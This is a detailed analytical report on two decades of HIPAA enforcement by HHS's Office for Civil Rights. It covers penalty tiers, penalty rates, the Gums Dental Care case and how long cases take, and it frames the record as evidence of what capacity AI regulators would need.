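# What Two Decades of Health Privacy Enforcement Show About the Capacity AI Regulators Need

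## How is health privacy law enforced in the United States?

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main federal law on the privacy of medical information in the United States. Congress left the detail to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the three sets of regulations that people usually mean by "HIPAA": the Privacy Rule, the Security Rule and the Breach Notification Rule. The department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces all three, along with civil rights and religious freedom laws.

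### What the rules protect and who must follow them

The rules cover identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care, whether on paper or electronic. The Privacy Rule limits how an organization may use or disclose that information. It also gives patients rights over their information, including the right to a copy of their own records within 30 days, which the organization can extend once by another 30. In November 2026, HHS published a revised Privacy Rule that shortens the 30-day deadline to 15 calendar days. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives the compliance date as July 19, 2027.

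The Security Rule applies only to electronic records. It requires each organization to have administrative, physical and technical safeguards and to carry out a risk analysis, an assessment of the threats to the data it holds. The Breach Notification Rule requires an organization that has exposed unsecured health data to tell the people affected, HHS and, in some cases, the media.

Most organizations had to comply with the Privacy Rule from April 14, 2003 and with the Security Rule from April 20, 2005, according to HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024. The Breach Notification Rule applies to breaches from September 23, 2009 onward. OCR has enforced the Privacy Rule from the start, but HHS gave it responsibility for enforcing the Security Rule only on July 27, 2009.

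HIPAA directly covers three kinds of organization: health plans, clearinghouses (which process health claims data), and health care providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance bills, electronically. Contractors that handle health data for them must follow many of the same rules. These organizations and their contractors are called "regulated entities", and they range from national insurers to dentists working alone. HIPAA does not cover many other organizations that hold health information, including life insurers, employers, many schools and many law enforcement agencies, according to HHS's *What OCR Considers During Intake & Review*. The law professor Stacey Tovino notes in The Regulatory Review's *HIPAA's Strengths and Limitations* that the law also does not cover many health apps and some wearable devices.

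### What Congress added in 2009

OCR fined almost nobody in the first years. Tovino recalls that analysts described the law as "all bark, no bite", and that the first fine for refusing patients their records came in 2011, almost eight years after the Privacy Rule took effect. It went to Cignet Health, a Maryland provider that had denied 41 patients access. Congress had already raised the fines in February 2009 through the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act. TeachPrivacy, a privacy training company, describes the higher fines as a rebuff to the earlier weak enforcement.

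The original law capped fines at $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. A large hospital could treat even the maximum fine as a minor expense. HITECH raised the amounts steeply and tied them to the degree of fault.

HITECH also changed how cases reach the regulator. Before 2009, OCR relied heavily on patients to notice violations and report them. The act made organizations report their own breaches, and in 2024 OCR opened an investigation into every reported breach that affected 500 or more people. The act also ordered periodic audits of organizations that nobody has complained about, but OCR started none in 2024 for lack of money.

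HITECH made contractors, such as billing companies and data hosts, directly liable. Before then, they answered only to their clients, through contracts, and OCR could not fine them. HHS put the change into its regulations in January 2013, and the new liability took effect that September.

State attorneys general can now sue over HIPAA violations on behalf of their residents, and their work can overlap with OCR's. Inmediata, a clearinghouse in Puerto Rico, left the data of 1,565,338 people open on the internet between May 2016 and January 2019. It settled with 33 states. OCR reached its own $250,000 settlement with the company in August 2024 but imposed no corrective plan because the states' agreement already contained one.

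Finally, HITECH requires HHS to send Congress a yearly account of complaints, investigations, audits and penalties.

### One case from complaint to appeal

Gums Dental Care is a one-dentist practice in Silver Spring, Maryland. Its dispute with OCR over one family's dental records went through every stage of the enforcement process, which few cases do.

In the spring of 2019 a patient complained to OCR that the practice had not given her complete copies of her own and her children's records. OCR first decides whether it may act on a complaint, and most complaints end at this stage, called intake. HIPAA must cover the organization, and the alleged conduct must be a violation if it occurred. The events must fall within the past six years, and the person must file the complaint within 180 days of when they knew or should have known of the events, unless there was good cause for delay.

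This complaint passed, and on May 7, six days after receiving it, OCR closed the case with technical assistance, a letter explaining the patient's right to her records and encouraging the practice to check what had happened and provide access if appropriate. OCR also warned in the letter that a similar complaint might lead to a formal investigation. OCR uses such letters to settle eligible complaints quickly, and at this stage it makes no finding about whether anyone broke the law.

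The patient asked for the records again in June, got nothing, and complained a second time on August 2. OCR then opened an investigation. It can also open one without a complaint, which it calls a compliance review; nearly all of these follow a breach report. Investigators may interview witnesses, demand documents, visit premises and, if necessary, issue subpoenas, and regulated entities are legally required to cooperate. If the facts suggest a crime, OCR can refer the matter to the Department of Justice. Gums Dental ignored a data request in September 2019 and another in November. When OCR reached the owner by telephone between the two requests, she said "she was not going to do anything" and hung up, according to the later appeal decision by HHS's Departmental Appeals Board.

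When OCR finds a violation, it seeks voluntary compliance, corrective action or a settlement before considering a fine, and HHS reports that most investigations end in one of these three ways. Corrective action means the organization fixes the problem and sends OCR proof, usually without paying anything. An owner who had released the records and rewritten the office's procedures in 2019 would very probably have faced no further action.

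For willful neglect, or for violations serious in nature or scale, OCR typically asks for a resolution agreement. This is a settlement in which the organization pays money and usually accepts a corrective action plan under OCR's monitoring, which may last one to three years. OCR tells the organization that it is prepared to impose a fine and then offers to negotiate. The annual report describes the payment as "a reduced percentage" of the fine the organization could face. HHS's *Enforcement Data* explains that the payment is reduced because the organization has to spend money correcting the causes of the violation. Heritage Valley Health System, a Pennsylvania hospital network, paid $950,000 under such an agreement in February 2024. It also had to carry out a proper risk analysis, draw up a plan to address the risks it found, revise its policies and train its staff.

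OCR sent Gums Dental a proposed agreement on October 1, 2020. The owner turned it down, said that the patient had refused to pay a $25 fee and might use the records for insurance fraud, and asked to put the case before a judge. Neither reason was a lawful ground for withholding the records. A provider may charge only its actual costs of copying and postage, and a patient does not have to explain why she wants her records.

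Formal enforcement followed slowly. OCR invited the practice to submit any defenses or mitigating evidence in December 2020 and obtained the US Attorney General's authorization in July 2021. On March 29, 2022, it issued HHS's *Gums Dental Care, LLC Notice of Proposed Determination* (2022), which proposed a $70,000 civil money penalty, the formal name for a fine. Fines of this kind and settlements with a payment count as penalties, but corrective action alone does not.

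An organization has 90 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within HHS. OCR must prove the violation on the balance of the evidence, while the organization must prove its defenses and any claim that the fine is too high. The judge can raise or lower the fine. The loser can appeal to the Departmental Appeals Board, and a case can then go to the federal courts, which have overturned at least one HIPAA fine.

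The judge upheld Gums Dental's $70,000 fine in September 2023, the Board affirmed the decision in March 2024, and OCR made the fine final in October 2024, more than five years after the first complaint. Most organizations do not fight this hard. At least six of those that OCR fined in 2024 waived their right to a hearing. Memorial Healthcare System in Florida requested one, then settled for $60,000 before any ruling.

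The order of events suggests that technical assistance can also support a later fine, because an organization that has received a letter explaining its duty can no longer claim it didn't know about it. OCR relied on the ignored letter of May 2019 when it set the fine. In a similar case, OCR notified Oregon Health and Science University of a possible violation and closed a first complaint about access to records in 2020. It received a second complaint in January 2021 because some of the records were still missing, and it fined the university $200,000 in 2024.

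### Four tiers of fault

The possible fine matters even when OCR never imposes it, because a settlement is a discount on that fine. HITECH set four tiers of fines. The lowest covers organizations that did not know of the violation and could not have known with reasonable diligence. The second, "reasonable cause," covers organizations that knew or should have known but did not act with willful neglect. The top two tiers cover willful neglect, which means conscious disregard of the rules or reckless indifference to them. The third applies if the organization corrected the violation within 30 days, and the fourth applies if it did not.

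HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), published in the Federal Register on January 28, sets the current penalty amounts. They will last longer than usual because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the October 2025 price data needed for the next adjustment. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the existing figures.

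| Degree of fault | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Yearly cap in the regulation | Yearly cap under OCR's 2019 policy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | about $36,500 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | about $146,000 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | about $365,000 |
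| Willful neglect, still uncorrected after 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

The last two columns differ because HHS changed its interpretation of HITECH. For ten years it applied the top cap, then $1.5 million, to every tier. In its *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019), HHS concluded that the better reading gives each tier its own cap: $25,000, $100,000, $250,000 and $1.5 million, all adjusted for inflation. TeachPrivacy called this "a drastic reduction in HIPAA fines". HHS said it expected to revise the regulation to match, but the 2026 table still lists the top cap for all four tiers, so anyone who reads only that table will overestimate what OCR can collect for less serious faults. The last column multiplies the 2019 caps by about 1.46 to match the growth of the top cap since then. Holy Redeemer Hospital in Pennsylvania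 settled in September 2024 for $35,581, which is exactly the lowest cap of $25,000 scaled to that year's amounts.

Each cap applies to one requirement in one calendar year, so an organization that breaks several requirements over several years can owe much more than a single cap. Violations add up quickly within a year because each day that a violation continues counts as a separate one.

OCR can discount a penalty deeply even without a settlement, as it did for Gums Dental, whose owner had refused to negotiate. OCR placed the case in the top tier, at $63,973 a day under the amounts then in force. For the 947 days from August 26, 2019 to March 29, 2022, that comes to about $60.6 million. (OCR's notice lists 209 days for the last part of 2019, where the calendar gives 128, but the cap applies either way.) The yearly cap of $1,919,173 cut the total to $7,676,692 for the four calendar years.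 OCR then considered the size of the practice, the pandemic and the risk that a maximum fine would leave local patients without a dentist, and proposed $70,000, less than 1 percent of what the law allowed.

### Why this record is useful for AI

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) has enforced HIPAA since 2003. It is a small office that must judge technical questions across a very large number of organizations. OCR has published figures on this work for more than twenty years, which makes it possible to measure what such an office does in practice with its legal powers. Most laws on artificial intelligence are too new to have an enforcement history.

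## How often did a violation end in a penalty?

In 2024, OCR closed 29,025 HIPAA cases and penalized 22 organizations, about one for every 1,300 cases. That ratio understates how often violations were penalized, because most of the cases never came close to finding a violation. Among the cases in which OCR made an organization change something, about one in 60 ended in a penalty.

### The cases closed in 2024

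OCR began the year with 2,955 open complaints, received another 30,256 and closed 28,228, according to HHS. It closed 17,466 of these (62 percent) at intake, without investigating. HHS defines this category to include complaints that failed OCR's eligibility tests, complaints from people who refused to let OCR disclose their information during an investigation, and cases that OCR "otherwise decides not to investigate". The annual report gives no count for each reason, so it is unclear how many of the 17,466 complaints were valid.

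Another 9,392 complaints (33 percent) ended with technical assistance, like the letter that Gums Dental ignored in 2019.

OCR investigated the remaining 1,370 complaints, about 5 percent. It found too little evidence of a violation in 704, gave advice in three, and required corrective action in the other 663. Nine of those 663 also ended in a penalty, for a total of $1,180,781.

OCR closed 797 compliance reviews, 785 of which had begun with a breach report. It obtained corrective action in 670 (84 percent), gave technical assistance in 63, found too little evidence in 44 and lacked jurisdiction in 20. Thirteen reviews ended in penalties totaling $8,763,831. OCR probably found fault more often in these reviews than in complaint investigations because the organization itself had usually reported the breach. Investigators already knew that something had gone wrong and only had to determine whether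 the organization's safeguards had been adequate.

Nearly all of the 22 penalties concerned one of two duties. In 14 cases OCR found that the organization had not done a proper risk analysis, and in six a provider had been slow to give patients or their representatives copies of records. OCR had started enforcement campaigns on both duties, patient access in 2019 and risk analysis in 2024. An organization that broke some other rule was very unlikely to pay anything that year.

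The annual report contains two errors that affect these numbers. In its five-year table, HHS lists 797 compliance reviews as "initiated" in 2024, but that is the number OCR completed. According to the text, OCR opened 730, which matches the breakdown given there (663 after large breaches, two after smaller ones and 65 for other reasons). As a result, the table shows new reviews rising by 3 percent from 2023 and by 7 percent from 2020, when they actually fell by about 6 percent and 2 percent. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, repeated the 797 in *OCR Reports to Congress on HIPAA Compliance and Data Breaches in 2024*. The second error is in the appendix, which lists the settlement with Cascade Eye and Skin Centers as $2,500,000. The nine complaint penalties add up to the official total only if Cascade paid $250,000, the amount that HIPAA Journal lists.

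### Which cases to count

The penalty rate depends on which cases the 22 penalties are compared with. The table below gives four calculations from the 2024 counts.

| Penalties as a share of | Complaints | Compliance reviews | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases closed | 1 in 3,136 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 1,319 |
| Cases that got past intake | 1 in 1,196 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 525 |
| Cases investigated | 1 in 152 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 98 |
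| Cases with corrective action | 1 in 74 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 61 |

The first row shows how likely a case that reached OCR was to end in a penalty. It understates how strict the office was, because it includes cases against organizations the law does not cover, such as life insurers, which OCR could not fine. Even if OCR had penalized every organization from which it obtained corrective action, the rate would have been 1 in 22.

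The second row leaves out the complaints that OCR closed at intake and the 20 reviews where it had no jurisdiction. This assumes that none of the complaints closed at intake was valid. Since some may have been, the rate for cases that OCR could have pursued is between 1 in 525 and 1 in 1,319.

An organization that learned it was under investigation had about a 1 percent chance of a penalty and a 62 percent chance of having to change something (third row).

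The last row is the closest measure of how often a violation ended in a penalty. OCR penalized 22 of the 1,333 organizations that had to take corrective action, or 1.7 percent. This rate is probably too high, because it leaves out the 9,392 complaints that ended with technical assistance, some of which must have involved violations. If 48 percent of them did, the same as the share of investigated complaints that led to corrective action, there would have been about 5,900 violations in total, and OCR would have penalized 1 in 270. The true share could be much higher or lower, because OCR chooses which complaints to investigate. None of these rates includes violations that nobody reported.

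The table also shows that a compliance review was about 50 times as likely to end in a penalty as a complaint was. Among cases with corrective action, however, the rates were close, at 1 in 52 for compliance reviews and 1 in 74 for complaints, so OCR was only slightly harsher with organizations that had suffered breaches. Most of the gap arises earlier, because OCR investigates every large breach but only about one complaint in 20.

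### From 2003 to 2026

No single HHS publication covers the whole period, so the next table combines several sources. Most of the complaint counts come from HHS, including those for later years, which are from *Health Information Privacy Complaints (2018-2021)* and the 2024 annual report. The 2016 count comes from Trotter's *Reviewing HIPAA enforcement data*. Trotter also noticed that HHS had published two sets of figures for 2013 to 2015, which differ by less than 2 percent.

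The penalty counts come from OCR's list of announcements, HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, which runs to August 2025, and from HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Violation Fines*, which gives the amounts for recent years. The table counts penalties in the year OCR announced them. It shows 16 for 2024 rather than 22 because OCR announced nine of that year's 22 penalties in early 2025, and three of the 16 came from earlier agreements.

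Italics mark estimates, and dashes mark missing figures. "At least" means the sum includes only the amounts in OCR's headlines, except in 2026, where it means one amount is missing.

| Year | Complaints received | Complaint investigations closed | Penalties announced | Amount (millions) | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 (from April) | 3,742 | 339 | 0 | $0 | Privacy Rule takes effect |
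| 2004 | 6,534 | 1,393 | 0 | $0 | |
| 2005 | 6,866 | 1,804 | 0 | $0 | |
| 2006 | 7,362 | 2,471 | 0 | $0 | |
| 2007 | 8,221 | *3,600* | 0 | $0 | |
| 2008 | 8,729 | *3,600* | 1 | — | First settlement |
| 2009 | 7,586 | *3,600* | 1 | — | |
| 2010 | 8,752 | *3,600* | 2 | — | |
| 2011 | 8,987 | *3,600* | 3 | — | First fine |
| 2012 | 10,379 | *3,600* | 5 | at least $4.7 | |
| 2013 | 12,825 | *1,600* | 5 | at least $2.4 | |
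| 2014 | 18,015 | *1,600* | 7 | at least $7.6 | |
| 2015 | 17,643 | *1,600* | 6 | at least $5.0 | |
| 2016 | 21,381 | *1,600* | 13 | at least $22.4 | |
| 2017 | *22,000 to 25,000* | *1,600* | 10 | at least $9.3 | |
| 2018 | 25,912 | *1,600* | 10 | $26 | Most money |
| 2019 | 28,261 | *1,600* | 11 | *$15* | |
| 2020 | 27,182 | *1,600* | 19 | $13.6 | |
| 2021 | 34,077 | *1,600* | 14 | $6.0 | Most complaints |
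| 2022 | 30,435 | *1,600* | 22 | $2.2 | Most penalties |
| 2023 | 30,968 | *1,600* | 13 | $4.2 | |
| 2024 | 30,256 | 1,370 | 16 | $9.3 | |
| 2025 | — | — | 21 | $8.3 | Slowdown after August |
| 2026 (to early November) | — | — | at least 9 | at least $2.6 | |

The investigation estimates are averages for 2007 to 2012 and for 2013 to 2023, calculated from running totals, so they don't show changes within each period. The 2017 complaint estimate is also calculated from running totals, by subtracting the known years. The 2018 amount comes from G2 Intelligence, which gives $12 million for 2019. The table shows $15 million for 2019 because it includes a $3 million settlement with Cottage Health that OCR announced in February 2019 with its 2018 results.

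OCR received 32,725 complaints by the end of 2007 without penalizing anyone. However, Healthcare Innovation's *New Figures on HIPAA Privacy Enforcement* lists 6,418 cases with corrective action in those years, along with 2,690 in which OCR found no violation. Relias Media's *Few privacy complaints are investigated further* reports an analysis by Dennis Melamed, who found that OCR had pursued only about 5,400 of the 22,664 complaints received by September 2006, or 24 percent.

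The first settlement, with Providence Health & Services in July 2008, came more than five years after the Privacy Rule took effect. The fine on Cignet Health followed in February 2011. By then OCR had received about 58,000 complaints.

Over the next decade, complaints more than tripled and investigations fell by more than half. Up to 2012, OCR had investigated 39 percent of the complaints it resolved, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *HHS Report Highlights HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Compliance Trends* (2014). In 2024 it investigated 5 percent. Early technical assistance seems to have replaced many of these investigations. Covington's breakdown sorts every resolved complaint as either not actionable or investigated, but HHS reports that by October 2024 OCR had closed 67,873 cases with early technical assistance.

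Investigated complaints also became less likely to end in corrective action. By HHS's counts, OCR obtained it in about three quarters of the investigated complaints it closed in 2003 and 2004. *OCR's Report to Congress Shows Increase in Complaints* gives 44 percent for 2021, and the figure for 2024 was 48 percent. One possible reason for the drop is that OCR now resolves the obvious cases with a letter and investigates the doubtful ones.

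Penalties grew much less than complaints did. From 2016 to 2025, OCR announced between 10 and 22 penalties a year. It collected the most money in 2018, when a single settlement with the insurer Anthem accounted for $16 million of the year's $26 million. The 22 penalties in 2022 were the most in any year, but they brought in only $2.2 million, and 17 of them were for failures to give patients their records. OCR therefore raised its count that year largely by choosing cases that are fairly simple to prove, since the investigator mainly needs the date of the request and the date the records arrived.

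### The slowdown after August 2025

OCR announced 19 penalties between January 7 and August 18, 2025, but only two in the rest of the year. The first of those two was a settlement with Cadia Healthcare, which had posted patients' stories on social media without proper permission. The second, on December 16, was with Concentra, an occupational health company that took more than a year to give a patient his records. It was the 54th case in OCR's campaign on patient access, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action*.

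At least nine more penalties followed by early November 2026. Two small settlements came early in the year, and on April 23 HHS announced four penalties over ransomware attacks, totaling $1,165,000. HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts on June 18, and one with a healthcare system, apparently OSF Healthcare, followed on July 29. *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach* (Jaeger, 2026) reported that payment two weeks later. Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania settled for $800,000 on October 29.

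The drop is real but smaller than it appears from the raw counts. OCR announced 19 penalties in the first seven and a half months of 2025, but nine of them were for cases it had finished in 2024. That leaves 10, compared with 11 in the following 14 months. The monthly rate fell by roughly 40 percent, while the office was also losing staff.

By October 31, 2024, HHS had counted 374,321 complaints since 2003 and 152 penalties worth $144,878,972. It used to update these totals every month, but it had posted no newer ones by August 2026. OCR's announcements through October 2024 add up to 153 penalties and about $149 million. The difference matches a $4.3 million fine on a Texas cancer center, which a federal appeals court later overturned. Adding the announcements since October 2024 brings the total to about 187 penalties and at least $158 million.

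2024 was a strict year by OCR's own standards. Since 2003, the office had imposed 152 penalties and had required changes or given advice after investigation in 31,191 cases, which is one penalty for every 205 such cases. The true long-run rate is lower because the penalties include those that followed breaches, while the running totals leave out most breach investigations. They include only 1,193 compliance reviews since 2003, although OCR opened about 3,600 between 2020 and 2024.

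### Weak enforcement or a policy of correction?

Since the first years, critics have read these numbers as a failure to enforce the law. Healthcare Innovation pointed out early on that OCR had never fined anyone and had not explained what its thousands of corrective actions consisted of. HIPAA Journal later counted 130 penalties up to February 2023 and called them "relatively rare".

The Lehigh Valley settlement shows why some observers find even the penalties mild. In 2023, attackers stole clinical photographs of patients and posted them online when the hospital network did not pay a ransom. OCR found five failures, including a missing risk analysis and late notice to the people affected. The health lawyer Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, calls the $800,000 payment relatively light, given how bad the outcome was and how much the network could afford. Patients had already won $65 million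 in a class action settlement. Fisher wonders whether OCR was more lenient for that reason, but expects that outsiders will never fully know how it set the amount.

OCR attributes the same record to its deliberate choice to seek correction before punishment. Its main argument is that a fine punishes an organization for what it did to one patient or in one breach, whereas new procedures and training protect everyone the organization treats. HHS calls the resulting change "systemic" and says that OCR has applied corrective measures in every case where an investigation indicated noncompliance. As early as 2008, HHS's *Compliance and Enforcement* similarly credited the program with significant improvements in privacy practices.

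OCR also has a legal reason to prefer settlements, because it cannot impose a corrective action plan along with a civil money penalty. It can get a plan only if the organization agrees, HIPAA Journal explains. Nine of the 22 penalties in 2024 were civil money penalties rather than settlements, so in those cases OCR collected money but gained no power to monitor whether the organizations fixed their problems. OCR also expects publicity to have some effect on organizations it never investigates. HHS says its settlement announcements remind the rest of the industry of its obligations.

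OCR's argument is strongest for the 1,333 cases with corrective action. A clinic that has rewritten its procedures, trained its staff and sent OCR the proof has had to do real work, even if it paid no fine. But the annual report gives no figures on how many of these organizations broke the rules again, so the claim of lasting change is supported mostly by OCR's own assertion.

The argument is much weaker for the complaints that OCR closed with advice and no finding. There were 9,392 of these, seven times as many. OCR learned only through second complaints that Gums Dental and Oregon Health and Science University had still not handed over all the records. Other patients may have given up rather than complain again.

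Some of the evidence also points to limited capacity. The number of penalties has stayed within the same narrow range since 2016, though it should have grown with complaints and breach reports if OCR penalized a fixed share of serious violations. OCR's rules allow it to close an investigation when an organization has taken steps to comply and OCR's resources would be, in HHS's words, "more effectively deployed in other cases". OCR also seems to consider its current penalties insufficient, since according to HIPAA Journal it has been pressing Congress to raise them to strengthen deterrence.

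Each of the two readings explains part of the record. A preference for correction explains why a provider that promptly hands over a patient's file pays nothing, but not why OCR did no audits in 2024, when it had no money for them. OCR's policy is to seek a payment for willful neglect, the most serious kind of violation. HHS does not report how many of the 1,311 organizations that took corrective action without paying had shown signs of willful neglect, so the published figures can't show whether OCR followed that policy or let serious cases go.

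## How long did cases take?

OCR closed most complaints within weeks or months. The cases that ended in a penalty in 2024 had usually been open for more than five years.

### The quick majority

HHS's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* for fiscal 2017, a budget request to Congress, gives OCR's own figures for how quickly it resolved privacy complaints in fiscal 2015. OCR took no more than 180 days to resolve 97 percent of the complaints that needed no formal investigation, against a target of 72 percent. It took no more than 365 days to resolve 70 percent of those that did need one, against a target of 68 percent. OCR credited the first result to a central unit that assessed every incoming complaint and either closed it or passed it to a regional office.

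OCR was slower with civil rights complaints, resolving only 35 percent of the investigated ones within a year. It attributed this partly to clearing out old civil rights cases, which raised the average age of the cases it closed. Any office can look slower in a year when it works through its oldest files, if its speed is measured by the cases it closes.

The annual report for 2024 has no such measures, but the flow of complaints gives an estimate. OCR had 2,955 complaints open at the start of the year and, by subtraction, 4,983 at the end, or about 3,970 on average. It closed 28,228 during the year, so a complaint stayed open for about 51 days on average. This estimate is rough because it assumes a steady flow, and the number of open complaints was growing. The average is low because OCR closed 95 percent of complaints without investigating them.

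HHS doesn't report how long cases lasted for the 1,311 organizations that took corrective action in 2024 without paying. The closest figure is the 70 percent from 2015, which suggests that most investigated complaints at that time took less than a year.

### The penalized cases of 2024

In the appendix to its annual report, HHS describes the 22 cases that ended in a penalty and gives dates for most of them. In the table below, each case runs from the month OCR received the complaint or breach report, or opened its review, until the organization settled or OCR made the fine final.

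| Organization | Failures found | Start | End | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holy Redeemer Hospital | One improper disclosure | Sep 2023 | Sep 2024 | Settlement | 12 |
| Elgon Information Systems | Risk analysis only | Jun 2023 | Nov 2024 | Settlement | 17 |
| Northeast Surgical Group | Risk analysis only | Mar 2023 | Nov 2024 | Settlement | 20 |
| Bryan County Ambulance Authority | Risk analysis only | May 2022 | Jul 2024 | Settlement | 26 |
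| Virtual Private Network Solutions | Risk analysis only | Dec 2021 | Nov 2024 | Settlement | 35 |
| West Caldwell Care Center | Access to records | May 2020 | Jan 2024 | Fine | 44 |
| Oregon Health and Science University | Access to records | Jan 2021 | Dec 2024 | Fine | 47 |
| American Medical Response | Access to records | Jul 2019 | Jan 2024 | Fine | 54 |
| Solara Medical Supplies | Several | Nov 2019 | Dec 2024 | Settlement | 61 |
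| Gums Dental Care | Access to records | Aug 2019 | Oct 2024 | Fine | 62 |
| Gulf Coast Pain Management | Several | Apr 2019 | Sep 2024 | Fine | 65 |
| Inmediata | Several | Nov 2018 | Aug 2024 | Settlement | 69 |
| USR Holdings | Several | Feb 2019 | Dec 2024 | Settlement | 70 |
| Warby Parker | Several | Dec 2018 | Dec 2024 | Fine | 72 |
| Health Fitness | Risk analysis only | Oct 2018 | Dec 2024 | Settlement | 74 |
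| Providence Medical Institute | Several | Apr 2018 | Jul 2024 | Fine | 75 |
| Heritage Valley Health System | Several | Oct 2017 | Feb 2024 | Settlement | 76 |
| Plastic Surgery Associates | Several | Jul 2017 | May 2024 | Settlement | 82 |
| Cascade Eye and Skin Centers | Several | May 2017 | Jun 2024 | Settlement | 85 |
| Children's Hospital Colorado | Several | 2017 | Sep 2024 | Fine | 81 to 92 |
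| Rio Hondo Mental Health Center | Access to records | — | Aug 2024 | Fine | — |
| Memorial Healthcare System | Access to records | — | Dec 2024 | Settlement | — |

The 20 cases with a start date took a median of 63.5 months, or about 5.3 years. Twelve took more than five years. Only Holy Redeemer's case ended in about a year.

Each duration is the difference between two calendar months, so it can be off by almost a month. HHS gives only the year of Children's Hospital Colorado's first breach report, but the case took longer than the median whichever month the report was made. The median leaves out Rio Hondo and Memorial. Rio Hondo's patient was still telephoning for her records in August 2020, so her case probably took about four years. Including both cases would put the median between 61.5 and 63.5 months, whatever Memorial's start date was. Counting the Gums Dental and Oregon university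 cases from their patients' first complaints would raise the median to 65 months.

These figures describe the penalties OCR completed in one year, and 13 of the 20 cases had begun before 2020. They can't show how long a case opened in 2024 will take.

Patients in the records cases usually got their files well before the penalty. American Medical Response, an ambulance company, handed over the records in November 2019, 50 months before OCR fined it. The gap was 37 months for West Caldwell and 40 months for the Oregon university.

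### Where the time went

Most of a case's length came before OCR formally proposed a fine. For the seven fines where HHS gives the date of the proposal and mentions no hearing, the fine became final one to four months after the proposal. In the five of those cases with an exact start date, OCR took 44 to 71 months to propose the fine.

The Gums Dental case shows how much time an appeal can add. OCR took 14 months from the second complaint to offer a settlement and another 17 to propose the fine. The judge ruled 18 months later, the appeals board ruled six months after that, and OCR took another seven months to make the fine final. Half of the total 62 months came after the proposal. The practice first tried to provide the records in May 2022, two months after OCR proposed the fine and more than three years after the patient first asked.

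Settled cases took about as long as those that ended in fines. The median was 65 months for the 12 settlements with a start date and 63.5 months for the eight fines. OCR tries to negotiate before it proposes a fine, so both groups may include long negotiations. HHS doesn't say when these began, so it is unclear how much of the time went into gathering evidence and how much into bargaining.

Gathering evidence can be slow because investigators depend on the organization under investigation for most of it, and some organizations ignore their requests, as Gums Dental did. OCR issued no subpoenas in 2024.

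Cases also grow while they are open. Warby Parker, an eyewear retailer, reported a breach in December 2018 and similar attacks in April 2020 and June 2022. Children's Hospital Colorado reported its second breach three years after its first. Montefiore Medical Center's $4.75 million settlement, announced in February 2024, followed 11 breaches between 2010 and 2022, according to the newsletter Report on Patient Privacy (2025). OCR merges complaints about the same problem into an open investigation, which saves work overall but can keep the first complaint open longer.

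Finally, OCR had fewer people to do the work. HealthITSecurity's *HHS Requests $78M in Funding For OCR in Next Fiscal Year* quotes HHS as saying that flat budgets and inflation had cut the enforcement staff by 45 percent. Reports of large breaches had meanwhile doubled since fiscal 2017. Further cuts in 2025 affected staff in New York and California, who had handled several of the largest cases. The New York staff had closed the Warby Parker investigation. The shortage very likely lengthened cases, though HHS has not estimated by how much.

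### The six-year limit

Under HIPAA's enforcement regulation, OCR has six years from the date of a violation to issue its notice proposing a fine, so it loses time whenever a patient or organization is slow to report the violation. Time spent on a later hearing or appeal doesn't count against the limit.

OCR came close to the time limit in two of the 2024 fines. Ransomware hit Providence Medical Institute in February and March 2018, and OCR proposed its fine in March 2024. Intruders began entering Warby Parker customers' accounts on September 25, 2018, and OCR proposed that fine in September 2024. The timing suggests that OCR acted because the deadline was approaching, but two cases are weak evidence.

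The limit doesn't always end a case, because each day of a continuing violation counts as a new violation. Suppose a hospital had no risk analysis when attackers breached its systems in 2017, and didn't complete one until 2021. OCR could still propose a fine in 2024, but only for the days since 2018. Each month of delay would remove another month of violations from the calculation, and by 2027 none would be left. This probably explains how OCR could still penalize organizations over breaches from 2017. Organizations can also agree to suspend the limit during negotiations, and HHS doesn't say whether any of these did. The limit is much stricter for a single act, such as Holy Redeemer's disclosure of one patient's file.

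### Did narrower cases move faster?

OCR's Risk Analysis Initiative, which began in 2024, focuses on one requirement. This should save time, because an investigator can ask for an organization's risk analysis and judge whether it was thorough without examining every other safeguard.

The 2024 cases seem to support this. In five of them, a missing or inadequate risk analysis was the only failure HHS lists. Those five cases took 17, 20, 26, 35 and 74 months, with a median of 26. The ten cases with several failures all took more than 60 months, with a median of 73.5.

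But the comparison exaggerates how much time a narrow case saves. The four quick cases all began in December 2021 or later, so they could not have lasted more than about three years by the end of 2024. Health Fitness, which began in 2018, was just as narrow and took 74 months. The records cases were also narrow, and the four with known start dates took 44 to 62 months. All four ended in fines, so the organizations had not agreed to settle. A narrow case is probably quick only if OCR takes it up promptly and the organization is willing to settle.

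### Cases settled in 2025 and 2026

The settlements announced in 2026 are a second group for comparison. The months in this table run to the announcement date because the signing date is known for only two of these settlements.

| Organization | Complaint or breach report | Announced | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the World Ranch Treatment Center | 2023 | Feb 2026 | 26 to 37 |
| MMG Fusion | Jan 2023 | Mar 2026 | 38 |
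| Lehigh Valley Health Network | Feb 2023 (attack) | Oct 2026 | 44 |
| Consociate Health | Nov 2021 | Apr 2026 | 53 |
| Spencer Gifts benefit plans | Jan 2022 | Jun 2026 | 53 |
| Star Group benefits plan | Oct 2021 | Apr 2026 | 54 |
| OSF Healthcare | Oct 2021 | Jul 2026 | 57 |
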